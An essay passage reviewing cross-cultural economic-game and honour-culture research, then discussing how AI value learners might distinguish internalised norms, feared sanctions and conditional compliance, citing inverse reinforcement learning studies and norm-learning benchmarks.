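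In 1996 Henrich ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon. Their average offer was 26%, against 48% among graduate students in Los Angeles who followed the same procedure. Most Machiguenga offered 15% or 25%, and only one person refused an offer in 21 games. These results challenged the idea of a universal sense of fairness, which had seemed plausible because students in Pittsburgh, Tokyo and Jerusalem played so similarly.

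To find out whether the Machiguenga were an exception, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues ran the game with 564 pairs in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, with at least a day's wages at stake (*"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, 2005). Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga and the Quichua of Ecuador to 58% in Lamalera, the Indonesian whaling village. Responses varied just as widely. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, nearly half of which were 30% or less. Hadza foragers in Tanzania refused 43% of offers of 20% or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half.

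Refusing a generous offer makes sense where accepting a gift puts you in the giver's debt, as in much of Melanesia. Players elsewhere also seemed to apply rules they knew. The Orma of Kenya played a different game, in which players can put money into a common fund, which the experimenter increases and divides equally. They named it after the *harambee*, a collection for a new school or road, and gave 58% of their money on average. In Lamalera, where crews divide each whale into fixed shares, 63% of proposers offered exactly half.

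These are large differences between averages, but people within each society also differed a great deal. Group membership accounted for about 12% of the variation in individual offers, which is within the range of cultural FST among the Kenyan herding peoples. Age, sex, schooling and relative wealth did not consistently predict offers.

Henrich and colleagues explained some of the variation between societies with two rankings. One ranked how much people's livelihood depends on cooperating with non-relatives, and the other combined trade, settlement size and political complexity into an index of market integration. Together they accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers. The fitted equation was

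offer = 0.261 + 0.021 × cooperation + 0.012 × market integration

The Machiguenga score 1 and 4.5, which gives a predicted offer of 34%. Lamalera scores 7 and 9, which gives 52%. The equation predicts the right order but understates the gap between their actual offers. The rankings were fairly rough, since the field researchers made them by standing in a line and swapping places until each agreed with their neighbours.

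### Markets, religion and punishment

A second round of experiments used a better measure, the share of its calories that a household buys. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich 2010) reports results from 2,148 people in 15 populations, ten of them new. The Hadza bought none of their food, while people in Accra and rural Missouri bought all of it. The stake was one day's local wage.

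All 15 populations also played the dictator game, which researchers had tried in only three societies in the first round. In this game, the second player has to take whatever the first one gives, so fear of a refusal can't explain a generous gift, as it might in the ultimatum game. Average gifts still ranged from 26% to 47% of the money. Communities that bought 20 percentage points more of their food gave about 3.4 points more in the dictator game and about 2 points more in the ultimatum game. The ultimatum results also matched the earlier ones in four populations that took part in both rounds.

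Followers of Christianity or Islam offered 6 to 10 percentage points more than others in these two games. This result is much weaker. It disappeared when the analysis allowed for differences between continents, because 89% of the sample belonged to one of these religions and the rest lived in only a few places.

In a third game, an onlooker had half as much money as the stake and could spend a fifth of that money to fine an ungenerous player three times as much. Willingness to punish rose steeply with community size. In the fitted model, the most common response in a settlement of 50 people was to punish no offer, while in one of 5,000 it was to punish any offer below half. Henrich argues that gossip makes people behave well in a small camp, but a large town needs strangers willing to punish.

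In these games, people who still live in small groups gave less and punished less than people in cities. This is hard to reconcile with the view, shared by Krasnow and Delton, that kindness to strangers is an instinct left over from life in small groups. If that were right, both should be about equally generous to an anonymous partner.

Low offers in these games do not show that the Machiguenga or the Hadza are selfish. Playing for cash with an anonymous partner resembles a market sale to a stranger, and Henrich suggests that players apply their community's rule for dealing with outsiders. A Hadza hunter who offers a stranger 20% may still share most of his meat in camp. The games therefore measure one norm, and perhaps not the one that matters most in people's lives. Michael Gurven and Jeffrey Winking (2008) found little connection between how the Tsimane played and how they behaved in daily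 life, for instance when contributing to feasts or to a village well.

Another weakness of the first round was that researchers ran the game in different ways. One explained it to the Aché of Paraguay by comparing it to sharing meat, and a few used invented offers to see whether people would refuse them. These differences could have affected the results, although Henrich and colleagues found no pattern linking them to offers. The second round used a standard script. Neither round can show whether buying and selling teaches people to be fair to strangers or whether fair-minded communities find it easier to trade. In the second round, all the measured variables together accounted for only 10 to 14% of the variation between individuals in each game.

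### Insults in a Michigan hallway

The experiments on Southern honour avoid some of these problems because all the participants spoke the same language and attended the same university. In *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues report three of them, with 83, 173 and 148 white male students. They counted a man as a Southerner if he had lived in the South for at least six years, and the typical Southerner in the sample had spent at least 80% of his life there. The students came from prosperous families, with a median income above $80,000 in the third experiment.

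In the first experiment, a confederate bumped into some of the male students and swore at them while observers watched their faces. The observers judged that 85% of the insulted Southerners looked at least as angry as amused, compared with 35% of the insulted Northerners. All the students, insulted or not, then wrote an ending to a story in which a man keeps making passes at another man's fiancée. Among Southerners, 75% of those who had been insulted wrote an ending with violence or a threat of it, compared with 20% of the others. Insulted Northerners wrote slightly less violent endings than other Northerners.

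The second experiment measured hormones in saliva before and after the insult. Cortisol, which rises under stress, increased by 79% in insulted Southerners and by 33% to 42% in the other three groups. Testosterone increased by 12% in insulted Southerners and by 4% to 6% in the others. In the third experiment, insulted Southerners came much closer to the football player before giving way.

Cohen and colleagues expected stronger reactions when other people witnessed the insult, but witnesses made almost no difference. That suggests an internalised norm, or at least a habit, since a man who feared only for his reputation should care less about an insult nobody saw. Concern for reputation may also play a part. Southerners insulted in public thought the witness would see them as less manly, but they did not rate themselves as any less manly.

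*Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019), a post on Ulrich Schimmack's blog Replication Index, casts doubt on the whole series. It compares the original article with the account in a textbook Nisbett co-wrote and finds the textbook version much too neat. The difference in anger in the first experiment was not statistically significant, and later experiments gave inconsistent results about emotions. Both hormone results had p-values of about 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about three times in a hundred. When researchers take many measurements, a few such results will turn up by luck. Several other measurements showed no effect, including the strength of the electric shock the men volunteered to take and their answers to questions about drinking and fast driving. Cohen and colleagues reported these failures and argued that an insult only has an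 effect when honour is really at stake, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the data.

The result in the hallway is much stronger, with a p-value below 0.001. But Replication Index reported no known attempts to repeat the experiments, so this famous finding rests on a few hundred students at one university. In the surveys, which are a useful supplement, Southern white men were no more likely than Northerners to approve of violence in general, but they were more likely to approve of it in self-defence or in response to an insult.

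### Herders and their descendants

The theory's historical claim, that honour norms come from herding, has had a mixed reception. In 2000 Rebekah Chu, Craig Rivera and Colin Loftin re-examined the county homicide figures that Nisbett and a colleague had used as evidence for it, and concluded that the figures did not support it. Pauline Grosjean (2014) found better support in records of where the Scots-Irish settled in the eighteenth century. Counties where more of them settled have more homicides by white offenders today, but only in the South. Grosjean argues that the norm survived where courts and sheriffs were weak and died out where the law protected people.

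*Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor*, by Cao, Enke and colleagues, found that descendants of herders around the world have more armed conflicts, and more conflicts motivated by retaliation. Revenge is also more prominent in their folklore and survey answers. This makes it less likely that the link between herding and honour is an accident of American history. But many descendants of herders still live in dry country with little policing, where a reputation for revenge may be as useful as it was to their ancestors. Comparing places therefore can't easily show whether their values are inherited or a sensible response to present conditions.

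### The children of migrants

Migration helps to separate the influence of family background from that of the surrounding institutions. The daughter of Mexican parents and the daughter of Swedish parents may grow up in the same American city, with the same laws, schools and employers. If they still differ in the way that people in Mexico and Sweden differ, the difference must come from something passed down through their families.

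Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli (2009) used this idea to study work and family size. They took American-born daughters of immigrants, aged 30 to 40 in the 1970 United States census, and compared their number of children and hours of paid work with birth rates and women's employment in their parents' countries in 1950. Women had about 14% more children if the birth rate in their parents' country was one standard deviation higher. They worked about 7.5% more paid hours a week if women's employment there was one standard deviation higher. Conditions in the parents' country in 1950 could hardly have affected an American woman's wages or rent in 1970, so her family's beliefs about women's lives are the most likely link.

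The effects are moderate, and most of the differences between these women had other causes. Migrants are also not typical of the countries they leave, and parents pass on money, education and genes to their children as well as beliefs. The association remained when Fernández and Fogli controlled for education and some other economic differences.

They also found that ancestry mattered more for groups that tended to live in the same neighbourhoods. A cultural explanation predicts this and a genetic one does not, because a child surrounded by people from her parents' country has more of them to learn from. But a woman with many Mexican neighbours may have a third child because she wants one, or because her aunts and the women at church expect her to. The study separates the effect of inherited culture from the effects of wages and laws, but not from the effect of approval by people who share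 that culture.

### Explanations without copying

People could also differ between societies because each person learns from experience which behavior benefits them. A Lamaleran who depends on a whaling crew will soon learn that being stingy leaves them worse off. If everyone in the village learns this separately, the village will appear to have a norm of generosity even though nobody copied anyone else.

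Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace (2011) objected that most of the cross-cultural studies had sampled only one or two communities in each society, so they could not distinguish a society's culture from its local conditions. In 16 villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of central India, Lamba and Mace ran a game in which players could contribute to a common fund. The villages differed from one another about as much as whole societies had in the earlier studies, and the size of people's social networks explained part of the difference. Henrich and colleagues had noticed something similar among the Tsimane, where a player's village was the best predictor of how they played. These results make it risky to treat one village as typical of a culture, but they don't refute a cultural explanation, because villages can have norms of their own.

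The best evidence against individual learning comes from peoples who live side by side. The Achuar and Quichua of Conambo, in Ecuador, mix and intermarry. Researchers paired them at random in the ultimatum game, so both groups of proposers faced the same chance of a refusal. The Achuar offered 43% on average and the Quichua 25%. In Chile, Mapuche farmers put 33% of their money into a common fund, and their non-Mapuche neighbours put in 58%. Local payoffs can't easily explain such gaps. But the samples were tiny, with 14 Achuar and 15 Quichua proposers, and 12 people in each Chilean group.

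Evolutionary psychologists offer another explanation, which doesn't require people to copy one another. Human beings may share an inborn psychology that produces different motives under different living conditions. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides called the resulting differences between groups "evoked culture" in 1992. Nicolas Baumard (2019) applied a similar idea to the Industrial Revolution. Taking what you can now and being wary of others makes sense when food is scarce and death is often near, while patience, trust and curiosity are more useful when life is safe. Baumard argues that people evolved the ability to adjust their motives in this way, and that growing prosperity in England made people more willing to invest, cooperate and invent.

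This could explain why offers rise with market integration if people in trading communities are also better off, but the data give it little support. In Henrich's second round, the share of food that a community bought predicted offers in the dictator game, but income and wealth did not. Baumard could reply that offers depend on how secure people felt as children, which a single year's income measures badly.

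Southern honour could also be an evoked response. Men everywhere may be capable of violent retaliation, and growing up where the law is weak may bring it out. The Michigan students are hard to explain this way, since they came from comfortable homes in the late twentieth century. The children of migrants are even harder to explain, because they grew up in the new country. If local conditions alone set people's motives, these children's ancestry should have mattered less.

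Societies with common ancestors also tend to share older customs. Carmela Guglielmino and colleagues (1995) examined 47 cultural traits in 277 African societies and asked whether each trait matched a society's language family, its neighbours or its vegetation. Family and kinship customs matched language most closely, which suggests that societies inherited them from common ancestors. Traits related to how people made a living depended more on the environment. Evoked responses may therefore explain much about how patient or trusting people are, but they explain much less about why some societies trace descent through mothers and others through fathers.

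### Twins and genetic differences

Genes also make people's values differ. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Twin studies therefore divide the variation in a trait into a genetic part A, a part C due to whatever twins in the same family share, and a remainder. If fraternal twins grow up in surroundings as similar as identical twins do, the correlations between twins should be

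r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = ½A + C

Subtracting one from the other gives A = 2 × [r(identical) − r(fraternal)]. A is the heritability, the share of the variation that goes with genetic differences.

John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing (2005) applied this method to American twins' opinions on 28 political topics. They estimated that genes explained 43% of the variation in overall conservatism and shared surroundings explained 22%. For party identification, the figures were 14% and 41%. Genes seem to affect a person's general outlook more than which party they identify with. Björn Wallace and colleagues (2007) had Swedish twins play the ultimatum game and estimated that genes explained about 42% of the variation in which offers they refused.

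The psychologist Geoffrey Miller used findings like these in 2022 to criticise shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner had proposed that year. Shard theory says that genes supply a few crude reward circuits, such as a liking for sugar, and that people build the rest of their values by learning from these rewards. Miller calls this close to a blank slate. He cites a review of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which average heritability was 49% and family upbringing usually mattered little. He adds that genetic influence often grows with age and appears in values that only develop later, such as those about sex or parenthood, whereas he argues that it should fade if learning took over from genes after birth.

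These findings refute any theory on which people's values differ only because of their experiences. They are weaker evidence against the idea that people learn most of their values. Suppose one child inherits a stronger response to praise than another. She will learn more from approval, seek out more of it, and may grow up to care more about her reputation. A twin study would count that difference as genetic, even though she learned to care about her reputation. Miller himself points out that behaviour genetics explains variation between people, not how a trait develops, and shard theory is about how values develop.

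Heritability is also weak evidence about why societies differ. Suppose researchers score attachment to honour in two societies and find the same average in both. Within each, the variance is 100, of which 40 comes from genes and 60 from experiences that twins don't share. Heritability is therefore 40% in both, and shared surroundings seem to contribute nothing. If one society then teaches every child an honour code that raises everybody's score by 20 points, its average will be two standard deviations above the other's, entirely because of culture. Yet a twin study in either society would give the same results as before, because raising everyone's score equally doesn't change the differences between people within a society.

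If a study pooled twins from both societies, the gap between the societies would add 100 to the variance, for a total of 200. The correlation would be 0.7 for identical twins and 0.6 for fraternal twins. Heritability would therefore fall to 20% and shared surroundings would account for 50%, even though neither the genes nor the way children learn had changed.

By the same arithmetic, a small effect of family upbringing is not evidence that culture is weak. In a twin study, C measures how much families within the sample differ. Children who all learn a norm from the same schools, neighbours and stories will hold it whichever family they grow up in. The Tsimane who played the ultimatum game accepted every offer, so a twin study of their refusals would have no variation to explain, whatever caused them to accept.

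Twin studies can't show that genetic differences between societies affect their values, though this doesn't rule out such an effect. A genetic explanation looks unlikely for the differences between the Achuar and Quichua of Conambo, who marry each other, and for those between the American North and South.

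## What a value learner infers from people who follow norms

When a villager in Lamalera gives away half of his money in an experiment, he may think he owes it, he may fear the consequences of keeping it, or he may be doing what everybody else there does. An anthropologist who compares averages doesn't need to determine his reason, but a value learner has to infer it, because it will act for him in situations where these reasons call for different choices.

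### One gift, three explanations

Suppose a man receives 100 units of money and gives 50 to a stranger while his neighbours watch. Sharing equally is the norm where he lives, and 80% of people follow it. At least three models explain what he did.

In the first case, he has internalised the norm, and keeping it is worth 60 units to him. In the second case, he does not care about the norm but expects that breaking it would bring a sanction as bad as losing 60 units. In the third case, he complies conditionally, and keeping the norm is worth 75 units times the share of other people who keep it, or 75 × 0.8 = 60.

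In each model he gives up 50 to gain or save 60, so giving leaves him 10 better off. Inverse reinforcement learning usually allows for mistakes by assuming that people choose an option more often the more valuable it is. Since the advantage of giving is 10 in every model, all three predict the same number of lapses, and watching him give a hundred more times won't help the observer tell them apart. The observer has to see what he does when something changes.

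| Model | Watched, 80% comply | Unobserved, 80% comply | Watched, 50% comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internalised norm | 60: gives | 60: gives | 60: gives |
| Expected sanction | 60: gives | 0: keeps | 60: gives |
| Conditional norm | 60: gives | 60: gives | 37.5: keeps |

The man who fears a sanction is the only one who keeps the money when nobody can see him. If compliance falls to 50% and the neighbours go on punishing as before, only the conditional complier keeps it. He values complying at 75 units times the compliance rate, which is less than the 50 units he gives up when compliance is below two thirds.

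One of the main reasons to estimate rewards is to predict behaviour in new circumstances. Rawat and Rust describe economists who estimated what Danish car buyers wanted while Denmark had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and then calculated how people would respond to lower taxes. This calculation works only if preferences stay the same when the tax changes. If some Danes choose a modest car because their neighbours drive modest cars, a tax cut will change what the neighbours drive, and therefore the "preference" the economists estimated.

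Suppose the man in the example has an assistant that handles his money, and 100 units arrive without anybody else knowing. An assistant built on the first model sends half to a stranger. One built on the second keeps everything and has reason to hide future payments from the neighbours. One built on the third sends half, but watches other people and stops when fewer than two thirds of them share.

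Giving the money away by mistake is worse for the man than keeping it by mistake. If he has internalised the norm and the assistant keeps the money, he saves 50 but loses something worth 60, so he is 10 worse off. If he only fears his neighbours and the assistant gives the money away in secret, he loses 50 and gains nothing. An assistant that considers the three models equally likely should therefore keep the money, even though two of them favour giving, because a two-in-three chance of gaining 60 is worth only 40, less than the 50 he would give up. Asking him would help, but if he fears his neighbours, he may also tell the assistant what they would like to hear.

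Mixed motives make the tests less informative. Suppose the man has all three reasons at a third of their strength, so that conviction, fear and conditional compliance each contribute 20 units in the original situation. Unobserved, he has 40 units of reasons and keeps the money. With compliance at 50%, he has 20 + 20 + 12.5 = 52.5 and gives. He therefore behaves like the purely fearful man in all three columns of the table. The observer could distinguish them by varying the size of the gift, since he would still secretly give any amount up to 40 units and the fearful man would give nothing.

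In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) report online experiments with 14,034 participants. In the simplest experiment, each participant worked alone, moving a circle on a screen to a traffic light and then to a finishing line. Participants started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The instructions included a rule to wait for green, but jumping the light harmed nobody and went unpunished. Even so, 70% of participants waited, as did 58% of those who first answered questions that made the cost of waiting obvious.

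This removes the sanction but doesn't separate people who follow the rule out of conviction from those whose compliance depends on others. Gächter and colleagues therefore also asked people what they would do if various percentages of others followed the rule or disapproved of breaking it. Someone who would wait at every percentage respects the rule unconditionally, while someone who would no longer wait below some percentage complies conditionally. They conclude that unconditional rule-following and social expectations together explain most of the compliance. However, the rule was trivial and came from an experimenter, whom some participants may have wanted to please. An AI system that only observes everyday behaviour gets even less evidence of why people comply, because it cannot control when others are watching them.

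### Goals and the way people pursue them

So far the man has always chosen sensibly, given what he knew. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what he wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all his biases and mistakes. His policy π is what he would do in every possible situation. A planner and a reward explain him if

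p(R) = π

They prove that for any policy π and any reward R, some planner makes this equation true. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces π satisfies it.

The theorem holds even when the observer knows the complete policy, so filling in every cell of the table above would not avoid it. If the man shares in all three situations, he may value sharing, or he may hate it and always choose what he likes least. He may also want nothing in particular and share out of habit, like the Victorian child who stands up whenever an adult comes in.

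Preferring the simplest explanation of the man's behaviour seems to favour absurd accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy. Some absurd pairs contain hardly anything else, such as a fixed script with no goals, or a reward of 1 for whatever the man does and 0 for everything else. A sensible account has to add a great deal, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price he will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price of wine less. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity therefore favours the absurd pairs, but they do not prove it.

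Their result about reversed goals is firmer. If a planner and a reward together fit the man's behavior, so does the opposite planner paired with the negative of that reward. In any reasonable programming language the second description is about as short as the first, so a learner that prefers simpler descriptions can't even tell whether he likes sharing or hates it.

A value learner can easily assume that people don't consistently pursue the opposite of what they want, since nobody seriously believes they do. Less extreme errors matter more for norms. For example, unobserved giving is evidence against fear of sanctions only if the man believes he is unobserved. If he thinks the chance of discovery is above five in six, the expected sanction exceeds 50 and he gives to avoid it.

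An observer can narrow the choice by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want, and by measuring separately what they believe about witnesses and about other people's conduct. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known, and learning from it how rewards and behaviour correspond. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) uses known goals to study how people infer preferences from behaviour. Participants predicted the choices of artificial agents whose preferences the experimenters had fixed, and their predictions were best matched by a Bayesian model in which people gradually revise their estimates of those preferences. But while an experimenter can pay someone a known sum per correct answer, she can't give them an internalised norm of known strength. A method that learns from paid tasks therefore has to assume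 that people pursue honour or fairness with the same skill and biases as they pursue money.

People often agree when they judge one another's motives, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they share assumptions that go beyond the data. A machine could use these assumptions too, but some of them seem to be cultural variants. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A machine that learned from Americans which acts count as mistakes might misread what an Indian user wants.

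The assistant could also consider a range of answers instead of looking for a single one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which deals with predicting AI systems, calculates the range of actions in a new situation consistent with an agent's past behaviour. For the man's secret payment, that range includes both giving and keeping. This doesn't help the assistant choose between them, but it shows that watching him in public hasn't settled the matter.

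### Whose goal explains the gift

In all three models, the man gives for reasons of his own, but other rewards also predict the gift. A reward for having descendants predicts it because generous people attract partners and allies, who help them raise children. A reward for the persistence of his group predicts it too, because onlookers learn the norm from each public gift, and groups that share may outgrow groups that don't.

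An assistant that adopted either of these goals could make him miserable. Under the first, it would spend his savings on a larger family, and under the second, it might spend them on teaching the norm to children and punishing neighbours who keep everything.

Some evidence counts against both readings. He may still give when he is too old to have children, or when he is about to emigrate and no one will learn from his example. But the theorem still applies, because someone who insists that his goal is descendants can always attribute this giving to his planner. On that view, the old man is pursuing descendants with a mind that evolved in small bands, where generosity usually helped people leave descendants. Armstrong and Mindermann consider reinterpreting human biases this way, as choices that were sound in an ancestral environment, but they object that this would require human goals to be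 roughly evolution's goals, "which is certainly not the case".

They are right, but the machine can't infer this from the record of gifts. It needs evidence about what the man knows and what would change his mind, and a decision about whom to serve. If the machine works for him, it should look for his goals, even if a reward for group survival predicts his gifts slightly better.

### Learning altruism from two groups

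Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tested whether inverse reinforcement learning could detect a difference in how much two groups help others. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino, to play a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two chefs in adjoining kitchens had a minute to deliver as many onion soups as they could. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other chef had to walk much farther to get onions. The participant could help by putting an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this left less time for the participant's own soups. The other chef was a computer program that regularly signalled for help, though participants didn't know it was a program.

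In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The gap is about 0.4 of a standard deviation, so the two groups overlapped a great deal. Culture may not explain the whole gap, because women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group. The researchers suggest studying gender as another influence on sharing.

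The learning system then received 2,958 short records of what players did after picking up an onion. From these it estimated one reward function for each group. If an onion in one's own pot counts as 1, the other chef having an onion counted as 0.27 in the function learned from Latino players and 0.08 in the one learned from White players. When the researchers applied both functions to six new kitchen layouts without further training, the Latino-trained system favoured sharing more than the White-trained system did in all six.

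Oliveira and colleagues also tried a different task, called Keep or Donate. At each of 100 steps, an agent with a higher income could give one unit of money to a poorer one, and the Latino-trained system again gave more often. But much of the transfer from onions to money came from the researchers, who decided by hand that "other agent has onion" corresponded to "other agent has the resource" and copied the weights of 0.27 and 0.08 into the new task. A system that gives more weight to another agent having money will tend to donate more, whatever Latino or White people would do. The researchers acknowledge that they never had people play the donation game.

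People's behavior can depend on how a situation is described to them, so a value learner may wrongly predict what they will do in a new setting. Oliveira and colleagues cite Lee Cronk's finding that Maasai men played an economic game differently when he presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. Surveys of values have a similar weakness. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) argue in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* that people express the same value differently in different settings, and that designers should ask which values matter for the system they are building.

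It is unclear whether the system had learned a value, a norm or an expectation. A player who shares an onion may care how the other chef does, follow a norm of helping people who ask, or expect the favour to be returned. The system described each moment of the game with 18 numbers, which recorded positions and who held an onion, but not whether the other chef had asked for help or had been helpful before. It therefore could not represent a conditional norm, and whatever made people share had to appear as a preference for the other chef having onions.

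Another part of the same experiment suggests that this mattered. In the second round, participants moved to the harder kitchen, and a random half of them got help from the computer-controlled chef. Back in the easier kitchen for the third round, those who had received help shared about twice as many onions per soup as in the first round, while the others hardly changed. The difference between Latino and White participants was no longer statistically significant. A fixed weight on another person's onions doesn't explain why one minute of help doubled people's generosity. Reciprocity would explain it, and so would a player's guess about how people behave in this game. The researchers didn't ask participants about their beliefs or intentions, and paid them the same however many soups they delivered, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

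### Estimating norms separately from desires

If norms and desires lead to the same behaviour, a learner could estimate them as two different things. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, do this by assuming that everyone in a community has desires of their own but follows the same set of rules. In their simulation, agents collect apples, which they like, and some apples grow on other agents' land. An agent chooses actions by

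personal reward − Σ P(v) C(v)

where the sum covers each norm v that an action would break, P(v) is the agent's confidence that the norm exists, and C(v) is how much breaking it costs the agent.

The learner looks for behaviour that goes against self-interest. Suppose that hungry agents take apples within reach 80% of the time if no rule forbids it, and 10% of the time if one does. The learner initially assigns a 5% probability to a rule protecting apples on other agents' land. Each time it sees a hungry agent leave such apples alone, the odds in favour of the rule rise by a factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. After three cases, the probability is about 83%. The cases are more convincing if they involve three different agents, since one agent may dislike apples.

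With five real norms among 68 candidates, the learner found 83% of the real ones within 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods had needed millions. But only 32% of the norms it inferred with confidence were real. Some of the false ones merely overlapped with real norms, while others came from coincidence. For example, agents cleaned the river regularly, so the learner never saw anyone move while the river was very dirty, and it inferred that moving at such times was forbidden.

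The method infers what a norm requires but not why people follow it, as the paper presenting it says. The cost C(v) could represent guilt or a fine. For the man who gave away 50 units, the method would infer a rule of equal sharing and a cost of at least 50, which is consistent with all three models.

Dividing behaviour into norms and desires also assumes that people have desires apart from their norms. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) rejects this, and criticises inverse reinforcement learning for treating preferences as causes that exist before society. On its account, the brain constructs a preference when it is needed, from memories, a sense of identity and the people present. A fondness for rock music would then come from the groups someone belongs to. If this is right, a reward estimated from a person's behaviour in one setting may not hold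 in another. But memories can be very stable, and so can the preferences constructed from them. If a man has eaten chili alone every evening for forty years, a machine can predict and satisfy that preference, however his brain produces it.

Reactions to a violation are more direct evidence of a norm than compliance is. Two studies from late 2026 tested whether language models can learn from such reactions. In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer runs errands in a simulated café or shop where the other agents obey a hidden and arbitrary rule, such as queuing in a zigzag. A red cross appears on anyone who breaks it. After 200 steps of practice, the best model, Claude Opus 5, finished its errands without a violation in 55.3% of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0% of tests, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was working out the norm.

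The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and hardly at all from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this rule, but revised the inference only after it was penalized itself. This is a serious weakness in a value learner, because people rarely break their firmest norms. Almost every woman on Yasawa kept the food taboos, so a newcomer there would often see women comply and rarely see anyone scolded. In the experiment, by contrast, Li and colleagues made sure that at least one agent in each community broke the rule.

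*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) used a subtler sanction. A model joins a group of AI agents discussing exam questions, and the others stop sharing their reasoning if its messages break a hidden rule, such as a requirement to include a certain symbol. Some members also have harmless quirks that nobody enforces. The models copied the quirks along with the rule, and those that followed the rule best also copied the most quirks. When messages were limited to 200 words and members had long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet, the models kept writing the sonnets and did worse both on the questions and at following the rule. Children copy more selectively, and imitate useless actions less when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

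Li and colleagues got a better result when they gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, which GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook for the norm. But they tested only eight norms that the model already followed perfectly, and a red cross is much easier to interpret than silence. Wynn and colleagues suggest that a learner should ask whether a response would still have drawn the sanction without a particular behaviour. The same approach would ask whether the man would still share if nobody were watching.

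### Rules that seem to do nothing

In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) warned against having a value learner discard a norm as noise because it has no apparent benefit. They call a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits somebody else, as with a speed limit, and silly if it doesn't, as with a dress code. "Silly" refers only to the lack of direct material benefit, and people may care intensely about a silly rule.

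One example comes from the Awá, who hunt and gather in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a fire, and keep the arrows warm. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A machine that learned arrow-making by inverse reinforcement learning might reasonably leave out the smoked feathers. But the Awá mock the one man who makes his arrows differently, with bright feathers and shafts 2.3 metres long, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. Bright feathers are for headbands and bracelets used in religious rituals, so a machine that put them on arrows would make arrows that fly well but offend the Awá.

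Silly rules can also help a group by letting its members learn whether others enforce rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents who had to decide whether to stay. When someone threatened to break an important rule, the victim gained 1 if the bystander was willing to punish and lost 1 if not, so staying was worthwhile only if more than half the members were punishers. The agents didn't know at the outset how many punishers there were. Silly rules gave them extra chances to find out without risking a loss as victims.

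A rough calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose 60% of members are punishers. Someone who has seen five bystanders has a 68% chance of having seen mostly punishers. If nine rules in ten are silly, she sees about fifty bystanders in the same time, and her chance rises to about 90%. In the simulations, when agents had lost confidence in a sound group, groups with many silly rules that were easy to follow survived more often and kept more of their members. When punishers really had become a minority, groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which was better for the members. But if agents already knew how many punishers there were, silly rules were only a burden. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) found a related benefit among agents that learn by trial and error.

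These results depend on the assumption that whoever enforces the dress code would also stop a thief. Real people may be strict about hats but ignore theft, in which case their strictness about hats is little evidence that they would stop a thief. The simulations show that useless-looking rules can be informative, but they don't show that any particular rule is informative.

A machine that treats all rules alike will also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect important rules to vary between societies only for a reason, and silly rules to vary for any reason or none. A learner should therefore more readily assume that a rule against dangerous driving applies in a new country than that a rule about hats does. When an assistant can't satisfy every rule, it should break the rule about hats first.

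Both pieces of advice require the learner to tell the two kinds of norm apart, and the Fijian taboos show that this can be hard. To an observer who knows nothing about ciguatera, a ban on eating moray eel during pregnancy looks as arbitrary as a ban on bright feathers. Failing to see a rule's purpose is therefore only weak evidence that it has none.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask what happens to a group when many machines join it and ignore its silly rules, as self-driving cars might on a motorway. If drivers treat the cars as bystanders, they take each unpunished breach as a sign that fewer people now care about the rules. If drivers see the cars as equipment, the cars don't mislead them, but each one replaces a person whose reaction would have been informative.

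## When a norm is a person's own value

Evidence that a person follows a norm as an end in itself is not enough to determine whether an AI that learns her values should help her follow it. Suppose a woman's parents taught her that pleasure is sinful. Years after leaving home, she feels guilty at every party, even when she knows nobody there, and she wants to stop feeling that way. The norm affects her without any reward or threat, but an assistant that helped her avoid parties would be acting against her wishes.

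Philosophers discuss this as the problem of autonomy, or self-government. They ask what makes a motive a person's own, so that she governs herself when she acts on it. Some look for the answer in her other desires or her considered judgements, others in her past or the society around her.

### Desires about desires

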